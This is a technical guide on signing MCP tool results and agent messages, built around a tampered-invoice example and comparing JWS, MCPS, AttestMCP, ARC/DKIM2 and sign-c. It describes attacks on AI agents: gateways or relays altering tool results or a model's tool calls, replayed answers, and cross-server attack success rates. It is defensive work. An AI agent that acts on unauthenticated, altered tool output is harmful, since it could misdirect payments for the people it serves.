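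A digest doesn't keep the request secret. For example, there are only 10,000 four-digit invoice numbers, so anyone who finds the digest in a log can hash them all and see which one matches. Guan recommends including a random nonce in the hash, but this only works against people who can't also read the nonce.

### Old answers to the same request

Suppose the supplier changed banks last night, and the accounts agent fetches invoice 4471 again this morning. Somebody at the gateway returns yesterday's signed answer, with the old account number. The request digest matches because the server, tool, arguments and customer are all the same, and only the nonce and the times differ.

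The accounts agent chose the nonce, so it can compare the nonce in the answer with the one it sent. Nobody could have signed that value before the agent chose it.

In Sharif's draft, the sender chooses the nonce instead. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) finds that MCP messages have no replay protection of their own and proposes a protocol extension in which the sender also chooses the nonce. The receiver must then remember each nonce for as long as the message's timestamp is acceptable. Sharif allows five minutes by default, plus one minute for clocks that disagree. Maloyan and Namiot allow 30 seconds and keep the last 1,000 nonces from each server, so if a server sends more than about 33 messages a second, the list could drop a nonce while its timestamp is still valid. If the receiver runs on several machines, they must share one list. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for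 authenticating users' messages to agents, the gateway checks and records each nonce in one indivisible step, so two machines cannot both accept the same message.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the check. *Chai* (2026) reports a test of a widely used identity service that accepts signed SAML responses, which are statements that a user has logged in. The service rejected every response with a tampered signature but accepted the same genuine response repeatedly. Its SAML library left replay protection to the caller, and the applications behind the service never received the response, so nothing on that login path tracked which responses had already been used.

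The payments agent did not choose the nonce, so it has to judge the invoice's age from its timestamps. A five-minute limit would reject every invoice that waits in the queue overnight, while the seven days in the example leave an old account number usable for a week. The supplier should set the expiry by how long it is willing to vouch for the account number, and the payments agent can apply a shorter limit to large payments. For large payments, the payments agent could also choose the nonce itself and have the accounts agent send it to the supplier. In a dispute, the company can still use an expired signature to show what the supplier signed.

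None of these fields prevents the payments agent from paying a valid invoice twice. The agent needs a record of what it has already paid, and it should not check that record by comparing whole messages, because two copies of the same message can have different bytes. Sharif explains that anyone can turn an ECDSA signature, a common kind, into a second valid signature for the same message. *Notarized Agents* (2026) treats receipts as one event if they have the same key, access token, action, input hash, output hash and time to the second. For invoices, the supplier's name and the invoice number are enough.

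### One audience and several consumers

The supplier may number each customer's invoices separately, so another customer may also have an invoice 4471. The `audience` field prevents a mix-up because the company's agents reject any result that names a different customer.

Access tokens usually follow a stricter rule, under which each recipient accepts only tokens that name it. If the supplier put `accounts-agent` in the field and the payments agent followed that rule, the payments agent would reject every genuine invoice. The supplier cannot list all the later consumers either, because it does not know which agents, auditors or courts will read the invoice.

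The strict rule makes sense for tokens because a stolen token gives the thief access. A signed invoice gives no access, so the field only has to identify whose invoice it is, and the supplier can name the customer, `company.example`, instead of a program. This also works when the supplier can identify only the company's gateway. The supplier should take the customer's name from the login or token it checked, since a caller could put any name in the request's arguments.

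Each consumer then compares the field with the customer it is acting for. In the example in *Audit trails*, Vouched's guide to its signed MCP responses, the verifying program supplies the expected audience. The payments agent would supply the company's name, and so would an outside auditor, who works for somebody else but knows whose invoices are under review.

An optional field in Sharif's draft creates the same conflict. It ties a signature to the TLS session that carried the message, so nobody can relay the message over another session. Only the party at the other end of that session can check the field. If the supplier used it, the gateway could verify the invoice, but neither agent could.

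### Canonicalisation

A signature covers bytes, and one JSON object can have many byte forms. These two texts contain the same invoice:

```json
{"invoice_id":"4471","amount":"1250.00","currency":"EUR","account":"DE89370400440532013000"}
```

```json
{
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": "1250.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "invoice_id": "4471"
}
```

The first is 92 bytes long and the second 109. They first differ at the second byte, which is a quotation mark in one and a line break in the other. A hash depends only on the bytes, not their meaning, so the two hashes are unrelated, and a signature made directly on the first text will not verify on the second.

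Canonicalisation means rewriting data into one fixed form before signing or verifying it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a widely used method, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the names in every object, writes strings and numbers in one fixed way and encodes the text as UTF-8. The order of items in a list stays the same. Both texts above become:

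```text
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":"1250.00","currency":"EUR","invoice_id":"4471"}

first bytes: 7b 22 61 63 63 6f 75 6e 74 22 3a
```

The supplier signs these bytes but can send the JSON in any layout, because the verifier canonicalises its own copy.

Numbers cause many of the failures. JCS treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, so 1250.00 becomes 1250. Sharif notes that JavaScript writes 1.0 as `1` while Python writes `1.0`, so a custom canonicaliser in Python can easily produce the wrong bytes. A genuine invoice then fails verification, which is inconvenient but doesn't misdirect any payment.

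Long integers are more dangerous. Double precision cannot represent 9007199254740993 and rounds it to 9007199254740992. If the verifying program rounds and the paying program doesn't, a signature on 9007199254740992 is also accepted for 9007199254740993. Rundgren and colleagues require long integers to be written as strings and recommend the same for money, as in the example.

Strings can change too. Software that reads a time into a date object and writes it out again may turn `09:15:00Z` into `09:15:00.000Z`, which breaks the signature. The verifier should leave every string as it arrived until it has checked the signature.

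Unicode allows more than one form for some characters, such as "é", which can be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent. JCS deliberately keeps the two forms distinct, so a gateway that converts the supplier's name from one to the other will invalidate the signature. The rule for sorting field names can also cause errors. RFC 8785 sorts them by their UTF-16 code units, but Sharif's summary of the rule refers to Unicode code points, and the two orders differ for some names that contain emoji. Plain ASCII field names avoid the sorting problem.

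An object with two `account` fields is worse, because some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The verifier might check one account number while the payment software uses the other. JCS forbids duplicate names, but the canonicaliser cannot detect the duplicate once a parser has discarded one of the values. The software therefore has to check for duplicates as it reads the original text, as the Rust JCS library *vr-jcs* does.

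A team can avoid most of these problems by signing the exact bytes and carrying them unchanged, as some signature formats do. However, intermediaries can then no longer reformat the signed part.

### Files, streams and links

Invoice 4471 may come with a PDF, which the person who approves the payment is more likely to read than the JSON. If the supplier signs only the JSON, somebody could change the account number in the PDF. The signed object should therefore also describe the file:

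```json
{
  "media_type": "application/pdf",
  "size": 184320,
  "sha256": "<64 hexadecimal characters>"
}
```

A file needs no canonicalisation because the hash covers its exact bytes, but the supplier and the verifier must hash it in the same state. MCP carries binary data as base64 text, and web servers often compress what they send, so the safest rule is to hash the file after decoding it and undoing any compression added in transit. An agent that shrinks an image before giving it to the model must check the hash first, because the smaller image will have a different hash.

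With streamed output, the consumer may want to start work before the supplier has produced the whole answer. Signing each piece separately would not reveal that a piece was missing or out of order. Guan links the pieces in a hash chain, which looks like this without its labels:

```text
chain₀ = SHA-256(request_digest)
Hᵢ     = SHA-256(i ‖ canonical(pieceᵢ))
chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)
```

The symbol ‖ means concatenation. After piece n, the sender signs chainₙ. Removing, adding, changing or reordering any piece gives a different final value. The chain begins with the request's digest, so nobody can attach the stream to another request.

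Suppose the supplier streams 3,000 invoices in 30 pieces of 100, and the connection breaks after piece 17. The agent never receives the final signature, so it knows the list is incomplete, which it might not have learned from TLS. If the supplier also signed the chain's value after piece 10, the agent can rely on the first 1,000 invoices. It could reasonably start processing those, but it should not report a total for the month.

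The chain also breaks if a gateway merges or splits pieces, even when the text stays the same. For a long file, where the boundaries between pieces have no meaning, one hash over all the bytes is simpler.

A tool may also return a link for the consumer to open later. A signature on the link covers the address but not the file, so whoever controls the storage can replace the PDF after the link is signed. The supplier can guard against this by signing the file's hash and size along with its address. The payments agent then checks the downloaded file against the signed hash and size, whichever server it came from.

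This does not work for a link to content that is meant to change, such as the supplier's list of unpaid invoices. Each version of that list needs its own signature and time of issue. Links can also stop working, so a company that may need the PDF in a dispute should save a copy when it first checks the hash.

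## Choosing a signature format for tool results

The supplier now knows what to sign but still has to choose a signature format. The format determines where the signature goes, how a verifier finds the right key, and whether the accounts agent can pass the signed invoice on to the payments agent. MCP does not define a signature format, so the options are general web standards and several recent proposals for agents.

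### WS-Security

Web services faced the same problem in the 2000s. Many companies exchanged messages in SOAP, an XML format that puts a header and a body inside an envelope. A SOAP message could pass through several servers and travel by HTTP, email or message queue. Engineers therefore distinguished transport security, which TLS provides on each hop, from message security, which stays with the message. WS-Security, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2004, provided message security by adding a signature to the SOAP header. A signed invoice would have looked roughly like this, with most of the detail left out:

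```xml
<Envelope>
  <Header>
    <Security>
      <Signature>
        <Reference URI="#invoice">hash of the body</Reference>
        <SignatureValue>signature over the list of references</SignatureValue>
      </Signature>
    </Security>
  </Header>
  <Body Id="invoice">
    <Account>DE89370400440532013000</Account>
  </Body>
</Envelope>
```

The sender hashes each part of the message that needs protection, lists the hashes and signs the list. The supplier could sign the invoice and leave the routing headers unsigned so that intermediaries could change them. A recipient several servers away could check the supplier's signature and keep the message as evidence. The payments agent needs to do both, and some government and health services used WS-Security for this purpose.

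The same flexibility made WS-Security hard to use. It allowed so many kinds of key, algorithm and reference that products from different vendors often failed to work together, so an industry group published a narrower profile. XML canonicalisation also caused problems, because the meaning of a signed part could depend on declarations elsewhere in the envelope. Moving an unchanged invoice into a new envelope could therefore break its signature. A later canonicalisation method fixed most of these cases.

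The references also created a security problem. The verifier followed a reference to find the signed part, while the application often looked for the invoice by its position in the message. If a message contained two invoices, the verifier could check one and the application could pay the other. In 2011, researchers led by a team at Ruhr University Bochum reported a flaw of this kind in the interface that customers used to control Amazon's cloud servers. An attacker with one request signed by a customer could run other commands in that customer's name until Amazon fixed the flaw.

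Most newer web services use JSON over HTTPS with access tokens, and MCP follows that pattern. A supplier that signs tool results can avoid the worst of these problems by signing one complete object, as long as the payment software reads only what was signed.

### JSON Web Signature

JSON Web Signature (JWS), an IETF standard since 2015, works this way. Its compact form is a single string with three parts:

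```text
BASE64URL(header) . BASE64URL(payload) . BASE64URL(signature)

header    = {"alg":"ES256","kid":"supplier-2026-1","typ":"tool-result+jws"}
payload   = the signed object for invoice 4471
signature = Sign(sk_supplier, BASE64URL(header) || "." || BASE64URL(payload))
```

Base64url encodes data using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so the string can pass through queues and logs unchanged. In the header, `alg` names the algorithm and `kid` identifies the key. The signature covers the encoded text, which is sent with it, so the verifier can check the characters as received, without canonicalising them, and then decode them.

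The encoding makes the message larger and harder to read. Without spaces, the signed object for invoice 4471 is 468 bytes, and the complete JWS is 796 characters. Nobody can search a log for the account number without decoding the entries. JWS also allows a detached payload, which the supplier sends separately as ordinary JSON. That keeps the invoice readable, but the verifier then needs exactly the bytes the supplier signed, so the canonicalisation problem returns.

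A JWS message does not always have a digital signature. Its `alg` field can be `HS256`, which means it has a MAC instead, or `none`, which means it has no protection. Some early libraries relied on this field and accepted unsigned messages as valid. The payments agent should therefore keep its own list of the algorithms and keys it accepts from the supplier, and reject any message that uses others.

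JWS is a container format and does not define a nonce, a request digest or an audience, so the supplier and its customers have to agree on those fields themselves. But the signature's validity does not depend on how the invoice arrived. The accounts agent can extract the 796 characters from the HTTP response, store them and put them in the message queue, and the payments agent can still verify them the next day.

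### HTTP Message Signatures

An HTTP message signature belongs to one particular HTTP request or response. Under RFC 9421, the server lists the parts of the response that it wants to sign, such as the status code and certain headers. The signature doesn't cover the body directly. Under a companion standard, RFC 9530, the server hashes the body and puts the hash in a `Content-Digest` header, which the signature can cover. For invoice 4471, the server could sign this text:

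```text
"@status": 200
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:<hash of the response body>:
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:<hash of the request body>:
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-type" "content-digest"
    "content-digest";req);created=1796375700;keyid="supplier-2026-1"
```

The last line is a single line in practice. The server sends the list of parts in a `Signature-Input` header and the signature itself in a `Signature` header. The verifier rebuilds the text from the message it received and checks the signature against that text.

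The `req` marker on the fourth line means that the value comes from the request. Here that value is the client's `Content-Digest`, which ties the response to the request for invoice 4471. The server has to compare that digest with the request body before it signs.

A supplier could add these signatures at its web server or load balancer without changing its MCP code. That makes adoption easier, but the signature then shows only that the load balancer sent the invoice. Anyone who can change the invoice between the invoice server and the load balancer would still get a valid signature on the changed version.

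The signature also depends on details of HTTP that are unrelated to the invoice. `Content-Digest` covers the body as the server sent it, including any compression, so an intermediary that decompresses the response invalidates the digest. If the server streams its answer, it can't compute the digest until the end, so it would have to send the digest and the signature in trailers, which are fields sent after the body. Many HTTP programs ignore or drop trailers. Local MCP servers that use stdio have no HTTP messages to sign.

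A gateway causes a further difficulty because the supplier answers the gateway's request, which differs from the accounts agent's and may have a different `id`. The agent can't compute the hash on the fourth line unless the gateway gives it a copy of the request it sent to the supplier.

An MCP library typically gives the agent parsed JSON and discards the headers and the original bytes, so nobody can check the signature afterwards. To keep the signature verifiable, the agent's software has to save the exact body, the status code, every signed header, the two signature headers and any signed values from the request. The accounts agent could send all of this to the payments agent, but a JWS carries the same evidence in one string.

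### MCPS

MCPS is a proposed security layer for MCP, and Sharif published version 01 of its specification in August 2026. It adds an `mcps` field to each JSON-RPC message. The supplier's answer would look like this:

```json
{
  "mcps": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "passport_id": "ap_<identifier>",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-04T09:15:00Z",
    "nonce": "<32 hexadecimal characters>",
    "signature": "<base64 text>"
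  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "result": { "...": "the invoice, as before" }
}
```

The passport is a credential that ties the server's public key to a name and a web address. A Trust Authority, which plays the same role as a certificate authority, signs the passport. Any organisation can run a Trust Authority.

To sign the answer, the server goes through these steps:

1. It builds the ordinary JSON-RPC message, canonicalises it and computes its hash.
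2. It generates a random nonce and records the time.
3. It puts the hash, nonce, time and passport identifier into a small object, canonicalises that object and signs it.
4. It adds the `mcps` field to the message.

The receiver then checks the message:

1. It confirms that the timestamp is recent and that it has not seen the nonce before.
2. It finds the passport and checks its expiry date, its web address and the Trust Authority's signature.
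3. It works out how far it can trust the passport and rejects the message if that falls below the required level.
4. It recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and stores the nonce.

The trust levels run from L0, which means no verification, to L4. At L2, the passport must come from an authority that the receiver already trusts. L3 also requires the authority to have confirmed who controls the web address, and L4 adds a security audit, authentication in both directions and a live check for revoked passports. The company should require at least L3 for invoices, because an authority that doesn't confirm addresses could issue a passport in the supplier's name to somebody else. The purpose of L1 is unclear, because the draft describes it as accepting a passport from any authority, but another rule reduces every passport without a trusted root to L0.

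The draft requires a client to confirm that the address in the server's passport matches the address it connected to. On a direct connection, this stops an impostor from using another server's valid passport. But the accounts agent connects to `mcp-gateway.company.example`, and the supplier's passport names `invoices.supplier.example`, so the agent would reject the genuine invoice. If the gateway signs the message with its own passport instead, the check succeeds, but the signature doesn't authenticate the supplier. To authenticate the supplier through the gateway, the agent's software would have to compare the supplier's passport with an address in its own settings, which the draft doesn't provide for.

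The payments agent would also need the supplier's passport. A signed message contains only the passport's identifier, because the two sides exchange passports when they first connect, so the accounts agent would have to forward the passport along with the message. The draft also limits a message's age to at most one hour, plus an allowance for clock differences, so an invoice that waits in the queue overnight would fail this check.

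Sharif submitted MCPS as an individual Internet-Draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. The IETF's document tracker lists no route to standardization for the draft's earlier version. Sharif has published JavaScript and Python packages, so a team can try MCPS. But version 01 still negotiates its settings during MCP's `initialize` exchange, which MCP had removed about three weeks earlier. A team using the current version of MCP would need another way to negotiate them.

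### AttestMCP

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot proposed AttestMCP, another extension of MCP. They reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 test scenarios. AttestMCP authenticates every message, but it also does a good deal else:

- An authority certifies which MCP features each server may use.
- Every message carries an HMAC, a nonce and a timestamp.
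- When a server asks the client's model to write text, the request carries a label with the server's name.
- The user has to approve any flow of data from one server to another.

The researchers tested the whole design at once, so nobody knows how much message authentication contributed. It probably contributed little, because the attacker controlled one of the MCP servers and could use its valid credentials to authenticate false results. The tests did not include a gateway that changed an honest server's results.

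The success rate fell most for attacks that spread from one server to another, from 61.3% to 8.7%. In a separate comparison in the paper, asking the user to approve each flow between servers reduced the rate to 31.7%, and forbidding all such flows reduced it to 8.7%. But forbidding them also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. According to the paper, AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its reported result matches the one for forbidding all flows. Some of the reported protection may therefore depend on blocking flows that agents need for ordinary work. The figures also assume that users read every approval request carefully.

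In the measurements, authenticating messages added little delay. Computing an HMAC took a median of 0.3 milliseconds. The complete design added 8.3 milliseconds to a message on first contact and 2.4 milliseconds once the client had cached the server's certificate, while a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

Only holders of the shared key can check an HMAC, and the certificate in the paper's example contains no public key that the payments agent could use instead. AttestMCP therefore doesn't give later consumers proof of origin.

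### Microsoft's message signer

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of security controls for agents, includes a message signer that also uses HMAC. The signer puts each message in an envelope with a nonce, a timestamp and an optional `sender_id`, and computes the MAC over all of them. The receiver rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that repeat a nonce. If every check succeeds, it reports the `sender_id` as the verified sender.

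A MAC protects messages only against parties that don't have the shared key. A gateway that holds the key could replace the account number, leave the supplier's name in `sender_id` and compute a new MAC. The accounts agent would then report the supplier as the verified sender.

The company could give each pair of supplier and agent its own shared key, which the gateway doesn't have. An agent could then identify the supplier, but the supplier would have to compute a different MAC for every agent that might use the invoice. With 300 suppliers and two agents, the company would need 600 shared keys. With digital signatures, 300 key pairs would be enough for any number of agents.

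The draft specification is ambiguous about what the MAC covers. Its text calls for a separator between the fields, but its formula joins them without one. A program that follows the text and one that follows the formula would reject each other's messages. Without a separator, the MAC also doesn't fix where one field ends and the next begins.

### Receipts from a proxy

A signed result comes from the party that produced it, whereas a signed receipt comes from a party that handled or observed the call and proves what that party reported. The Internet-Draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines receipts that a proxy can issue for MCP calls without any change to MCP. Each receipt records the tool's name, the time, and whether the proxy allowed the call, and it can also include a hash of the tool's output. Anyone with the proxy's public key can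 check the receipt offline.

Suppose the company's gateway issues a receipt containing the hash of invoice 4471. The payments agent can hash the invoice it received and compare the two values to detect any change the accounts agent or the queue made. The gateway also can't later deny that it reported that hash. But if the gateway replaced the account number before computing the hash, the receipt is valid for the false invoice.

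Farley states this limit clearly. A receipt can list evidence for a decision and name the authority behind it, but the proxy writes those entries itself. A consumer may count an entry as independent evidence only if the named authority signed it, the signature verifies, the consumer got the authority's key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the proxy does not control the authority. If the supplier signed such an entry containing the invoice's hash, the supplier's signature would give the payments agent proof of origin, but the supplier could have sent that signature without a receipt.

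Other designs change who issues the receipt or how. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the agent that uses the tool signs a record of the call, and the caller can add a second signature. Two signatures make it harder for either party to change its account of the call later, but they don't show who wrote the invoice unless the supplier is one of the signers.

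The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source design called cMCP, in which a program inside an enclave checks each tool call and signs a record of it. A consumer can confirm which program made the record. The foundation cautions that the design still requires some trust. Researchers with physical access to a machine and equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. Even if the enclave is sound, it can record only the invoice that reached it.

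### Signed agent cards in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a description that includes its web addresses and the kinds of login it accepts. *Card Signing*, a guide to the open-source agent framework AG2, explains that a server can attach JWS signatures to its card and a client can verify them. Both steps are optional, and each side can adopt its own independently.

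A signed card helps the payments agent reach the genuine accounts agent. If somebody changed the address in an unsigned card, the client might send its tasks to the wrong machine. A2A defines no signature or digest field for the messages that follow, so only the TLS session protects them unless the two agents agree on additional protection.

### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself does not sign messages. Its documentation lists the July 28, 2026 version as current, and the project's list of changes for that version includes no signing mechanism. On November 28, 2026, the project website's index listed 46 accepted and final proposals, none with message signing in its title.

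Tool Call Attestation (proposal 2787), which is not in that index, would sign tool calls. *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)* (vaaraio, 2026) implements a version that covers the agent's stated intent, the tools it wants to use and a commitment to their arguments. This could help settle a dispute about what the accounts agent requested. The implementation provides no evidence about the supplier's answer, because it drops the original proposal's optional acknowledgement field and leaves the recording of results to a separate extension.

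MCP does leave room for signatures. Any result can have a `_meta` block, and the Model Context Protocol specification lets third-party extensions define their own keys in it, provided each key starts with the vendor's prefix. The supplier could therefore put a JWS in an otherwise ordinary result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Invoice 4471 is attached." } ],
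  "_meta": {
    "example.supplier/signed-result": "<header>.<payload>.<signature>"
  }
}
```

Software that doesn't recognise the key can ignore it. The accounts agent's software has to verify the JWS and give the model the account number from inside it.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Who signs | What the signature or MAC covers | Does proof of origin survive a gateway? | Who can verify | Maturity |
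|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-Security | Usually the origin | Chosen parts of an XML message | Yes, if the gateway leaves those parts intact | Anyone with the public key | Standard since 2004, rare in new systems |
| JWS | The origin | One complete object | Yes, if the gateway forwards the string | Anyone with the public key | Standard since 2015, with many libraries |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The server or its load balancer | Chosen headers, a hash of the body and parts of the request | Rarely, because the gateway writes a new HTTP message | Anyone with the public key and the saved HTTP parts | Proposed standard since 2024 |
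| MCPS | The sender of each message | The whole JSON-RPC message | Only with an unchanged message and a different address check | Anyone with the passport and a trusted authority's key | Individual draft with published packages |
| AttestMCP | Any key holder | The JSON-RPC message | No, if the gateway has the key | Key holders | Research prototype |
| Microsoft's signer | Any key holder | The message, nonce, time and optional sender name | No, if the gateway has the key | Key holders | Draft specification |
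| Proxy receipts | The proxy | The proxy's decision and perhaps a hash of the result | No, because the evidence starts at the proxy | Anyone with the proxy's public key | Individual draft |
| A2A signed cards | The agent's operator | The agent's description | No, because messages have no signature | Anyone with the operator's public key | Optional part of the protocol |

JWS is the best choice for invoice 4471. The payments agent receives the invoice second-hand and possibly a day late, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the original connection. JWS provides this, has widely available libraries, and avoids most canonicalisation problems.

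An HTTP message signature makes sense when the agent calls the supplier directly and the company saves complete HTTP responses. A MAC is simpler when one company runs every program that holds the key and only needs to keep outsiders from changing messages. Receipts are worth adding to signed invoices because they record what the gateway did with each call, which the supplier can't know.

The main disadvantage of JWS is that the supplier has to invent the rest of the format. If 300 suppliers each choose their own field names and metadata key, the company has to write and maintain 300 verifiers. It would do better to write one short specification, covering the fields, the algorithm and where the JWS goes, and ask every supplier to follow it. If MCP later adopts an official format, the company would have only one verifier to replace.

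## Getting signed results through gateways that read or change them

Suppose the supplier now puts a JWS in every invoice. The company installed its gateway partly to filter and reshape results, and some of those changes invalidate signatures. If the payments agent rejects every result whose signature fails, legitimate changes by the gateway will delay genuine payments. If staff respond by accepting results that fail the check, the signature no longer protects anyone.

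### Changes an honest gateway makes

Whether a change breaks a signature depends on what the signature covers. The table compares signing the exact bytes of the whole response with signing its RFC 8785 canonical form.

| Change | Typical reason | Signature over exact bytes | Signature over canonical JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering fields or changing spaces | The gateway parses the JSON and writes it out again | Fails | Verifies |
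| Turning an event stream into one JSON reply | A filter needs the complete answer | Fails | Verifies |
| Converting the format, such as JSON to plain text | The text version is shorter | Fails | Fails |
| Removing personal data or secrets | Privacy and security rules | Fails | Fails |
| Truncating a long result | The model's context is limited | Fails | Fails |
| Merging several servers' answers | One question goes to several suppliers | Fails | Fails |
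| Answering from a cache | Repeated calls cost time and money | Verifies | Verifies |

A JWS avoids the problem in the first two rows because it carries the signed bytes in their own string, so the gateway can rearrange everything around them without changing them. The rows on conversion, removal, truncation and merging need more thought because the gateway changes what the result contains.

Caching leaves the signature intact, but a cached result carries the nonce of an earlier call, so the accounts agent would reject a cached invoice. That is correct, because the invoice's account number may have changed since then. For an hourly exchange rate, the company could drop the nonce and rely on the signed expiry time. The Model Context Protocol release of July 2026 added two caching hints, `ttlMs` for how long a response stays fresh and `cacheScope` for whether users may share it. Servers attach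 them to resources and to lists of tools, prompts and resources, but not to tool results, so a gateway that caches tool results has to guess how long they stay fresh.

A gateway in front of many servers may also rename tools so that two tools called `search` don't clash. If the agent calls `supplier_get_invoice` and the gateway forwards the call as `get_invoice`, the request digest that the supplier signs will not match the agent's. The agent's software needs a list of the original names, which should come from the company's settings rather than from the gateway.

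### DKIM and mailing lists

Email engineers have dealt with this problem since the 2000s. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's mail server signs each message and puts the signature in a header:

```text
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=supplier.example; s=2026;
    h=message-id:date:from:to:subject;
    bh=<hash of the body>; b=<signature>
```

The signature covers the headers listed under `h` and the body's hash, so relays can add other headers without invalidating it. The `relaxed/relaxed` setting puts both the headers and the body in a canonical form that ignores differences such as repeated spaces. The receiver looks up the public key in the sender's domain records, here at `2026._domainkey.supplier.example`.

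DKIM survives ordinary relaying, but a mailing list often adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the body, and either change breaks the signature. Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019) note in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* that scanning services also break signatures when they remove malicious content or replace links with safer ones. Under a policy system called DMARC, a domain's owner can ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail authentication, so people may lose legitimate messages because a mailing list changed them.

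### ARC and the intermediary's word

ARC was an attempt to repair this without asking senders to change anything. Each intermediary that takes part does the following:

1. It checks the message's existing signatures on arrival and writes the results in a header.
2. It makes its changes, such as adding the footer.
3. It signs the message as it now stands.
4. It signs the complete set of ARC headers, including those from earlier intermediaries. This last signature is called the seal.

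The headers are numbered, so the receiver can put up to 50 sets in order. The receiver verifies every seal and the newest message signature. The chain is still valid if older message signatures fail because later intermediaries changed the message. In the standard's example, the third handler records that the first handler's message signature no longer matches, while the chain as a whole passes.

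A valid chain is evidence of who handled the message and what each handler reported. The receiver cannot repeat the first intermediary's check, because the original message no longer exists. Andersen and colleagues therefore compare the recorded result to testimony rather than hard evidence, and advise receivers to be suspicious of every party that seals a message.

Suppose the company's gateway used ARC for invoice 4471. The gateway could correctly record that the supplier's signature was valid on arrival, replace the account number, and then sign and seal the false invoice. Every check by the payments agent would succeed. With ARC, the receiver has to trust that each intermediary checked properly, reported the results accurately and made only harmless changes.

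Email receivers could not decide whom to trust in this way. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that a receiver needed a reputation for every possible intermediary, and that nobody built such a system for the whole internet in ten years. Even early adopters used lists of approved intermediaries instead. ARC also recorded that an intermediary had changed something, but not what. Adams and Levine sum up the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust" and ask the IETF to retire the protocol. According to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), the IETF had not done so by November 22, because the working group's chair had proposed waiting for a successor.

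ARC did work inside single organisations, where the operator already controlled every server. A company with one gateway is in the same position. It has only one intermediary to approve, so it has no reputation problem, but it still has to consider what happens if somebody takes over that gateway.

### Undoing an intermediary's changes

The proposed successor, DKIM2, lets the receiver check the original signature after an intermediary has changed the message. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, require any intermediary that edits a message to attach a recipe for undoing the edit. If a mailing list changed the subject and added a footer to a ten-line message, the recipe would be:

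```json
{
  "h": { "subject": [ { "d": ["Invoice 4471"] } ] },
  "b": [ { "c": [1, 10] } ]
}
```

The first entry restores the old subject, and the second keeps only lines 1 to 10 of the body. The receiver applies the recipe, hashes the rebuilt message and compares the result with the hash that the sender signed. If the hashes match, the receiver has to trust the intermediary only for the footer.

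A recipe doesn't work when an intermediary removes confidential data, because the recipe would have to contain that data. The draft therefore lets an intermediary declare that the previous body cannot be rebuilt. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a receiver might accept this declaration from a service it has a contract with. This relies on trust, as ARC does, but only for the messages that need it. The draft does not allow the same declaration for signed headers.

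### sign-c

Luo and colleagues, who showed how much damage an altered tool call can do, also built a defence on DKIM's principle of signing selected fields. Their design, sign-c, protects a model's replies from the relay that carries them. It uses a signer at the model provider and a small local program, called a shim, next to the agent.

1. Before any traffic flows, the shim obtains the provider's public key and the rule that this provider always signs. Both must reach it by a route the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider or the shim's own signed installation package.
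2. The shim signs the agent's request. It can also encrypt the body, leaving the model's name and other routing fields readable.
3. The relay reads the routing fields, picks a destination and forwards the request.
4. The signer checks the request, passes it to the model and receives the reply.
5. The signer reduces the reply to the parts that determine what the agent will do, puts them in canonical form and signs them.
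6. The shim rebuilds the same form from the reply it received and checks the signature. The agent gets the reply only if they match.

The signed value in step 5 is:

```text
κ(c) = tool calls in order (identifier, name, arguments) + finish reason
b    = ⟨session, turn, Hash(κ(q)), Hash(κ(c))⟩
σ    = Sign(sk_provider, b)
```

Here q is the request, c is the part of the reply that the agent acts on, and κ is the function that puts each in canonical form. The finish reason field records why the model stopped, for example to call a tool. The session and turn numbers prevent the relay from replaying an old reply, and the request's hash ties the reply to its request. The usage figures and the prose for the user are not signed, so the relay can reformat them.

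The researchers chose this boundary after trying others on 439 pairs of original and altered replies to programming problems. Signing κ(c) caught every alteration without rejecting any genuine reply. When the signature left out the part the agent executes, it caught no alterations. When it also covered the prose, it rejected every reformatted reply. A signature over the raw bytes failed as soon as one field moved.

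On a separate set of everyday agent tasks, the shim checked 694 genuine replies and rejected none. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 0.4%, or about four a day for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day.

The median overhead was 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the median 17,796 milliseconds for the model's reply. The signer accounted for 1.96 milliseconds, the shim's signature check for 0.59, and encryption for the rest. The signature algorithm needs only about 0.06 milliseconds to sign, so most of the signer's time must go on other work, such as preparing the canonical form.

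No model provider took part in these tests. The researchers ran the signer themselves, on the same relay software they had used for the attack, and argue that a provider's own signer would do identical work. The false-rejection tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing. They did not cover streamed replies that a relay reassembles or replies that it converts from one provider's format to another's, though relays commonly do both. An agent that runs code from the free text of a reply would also need a signature that covers that text.

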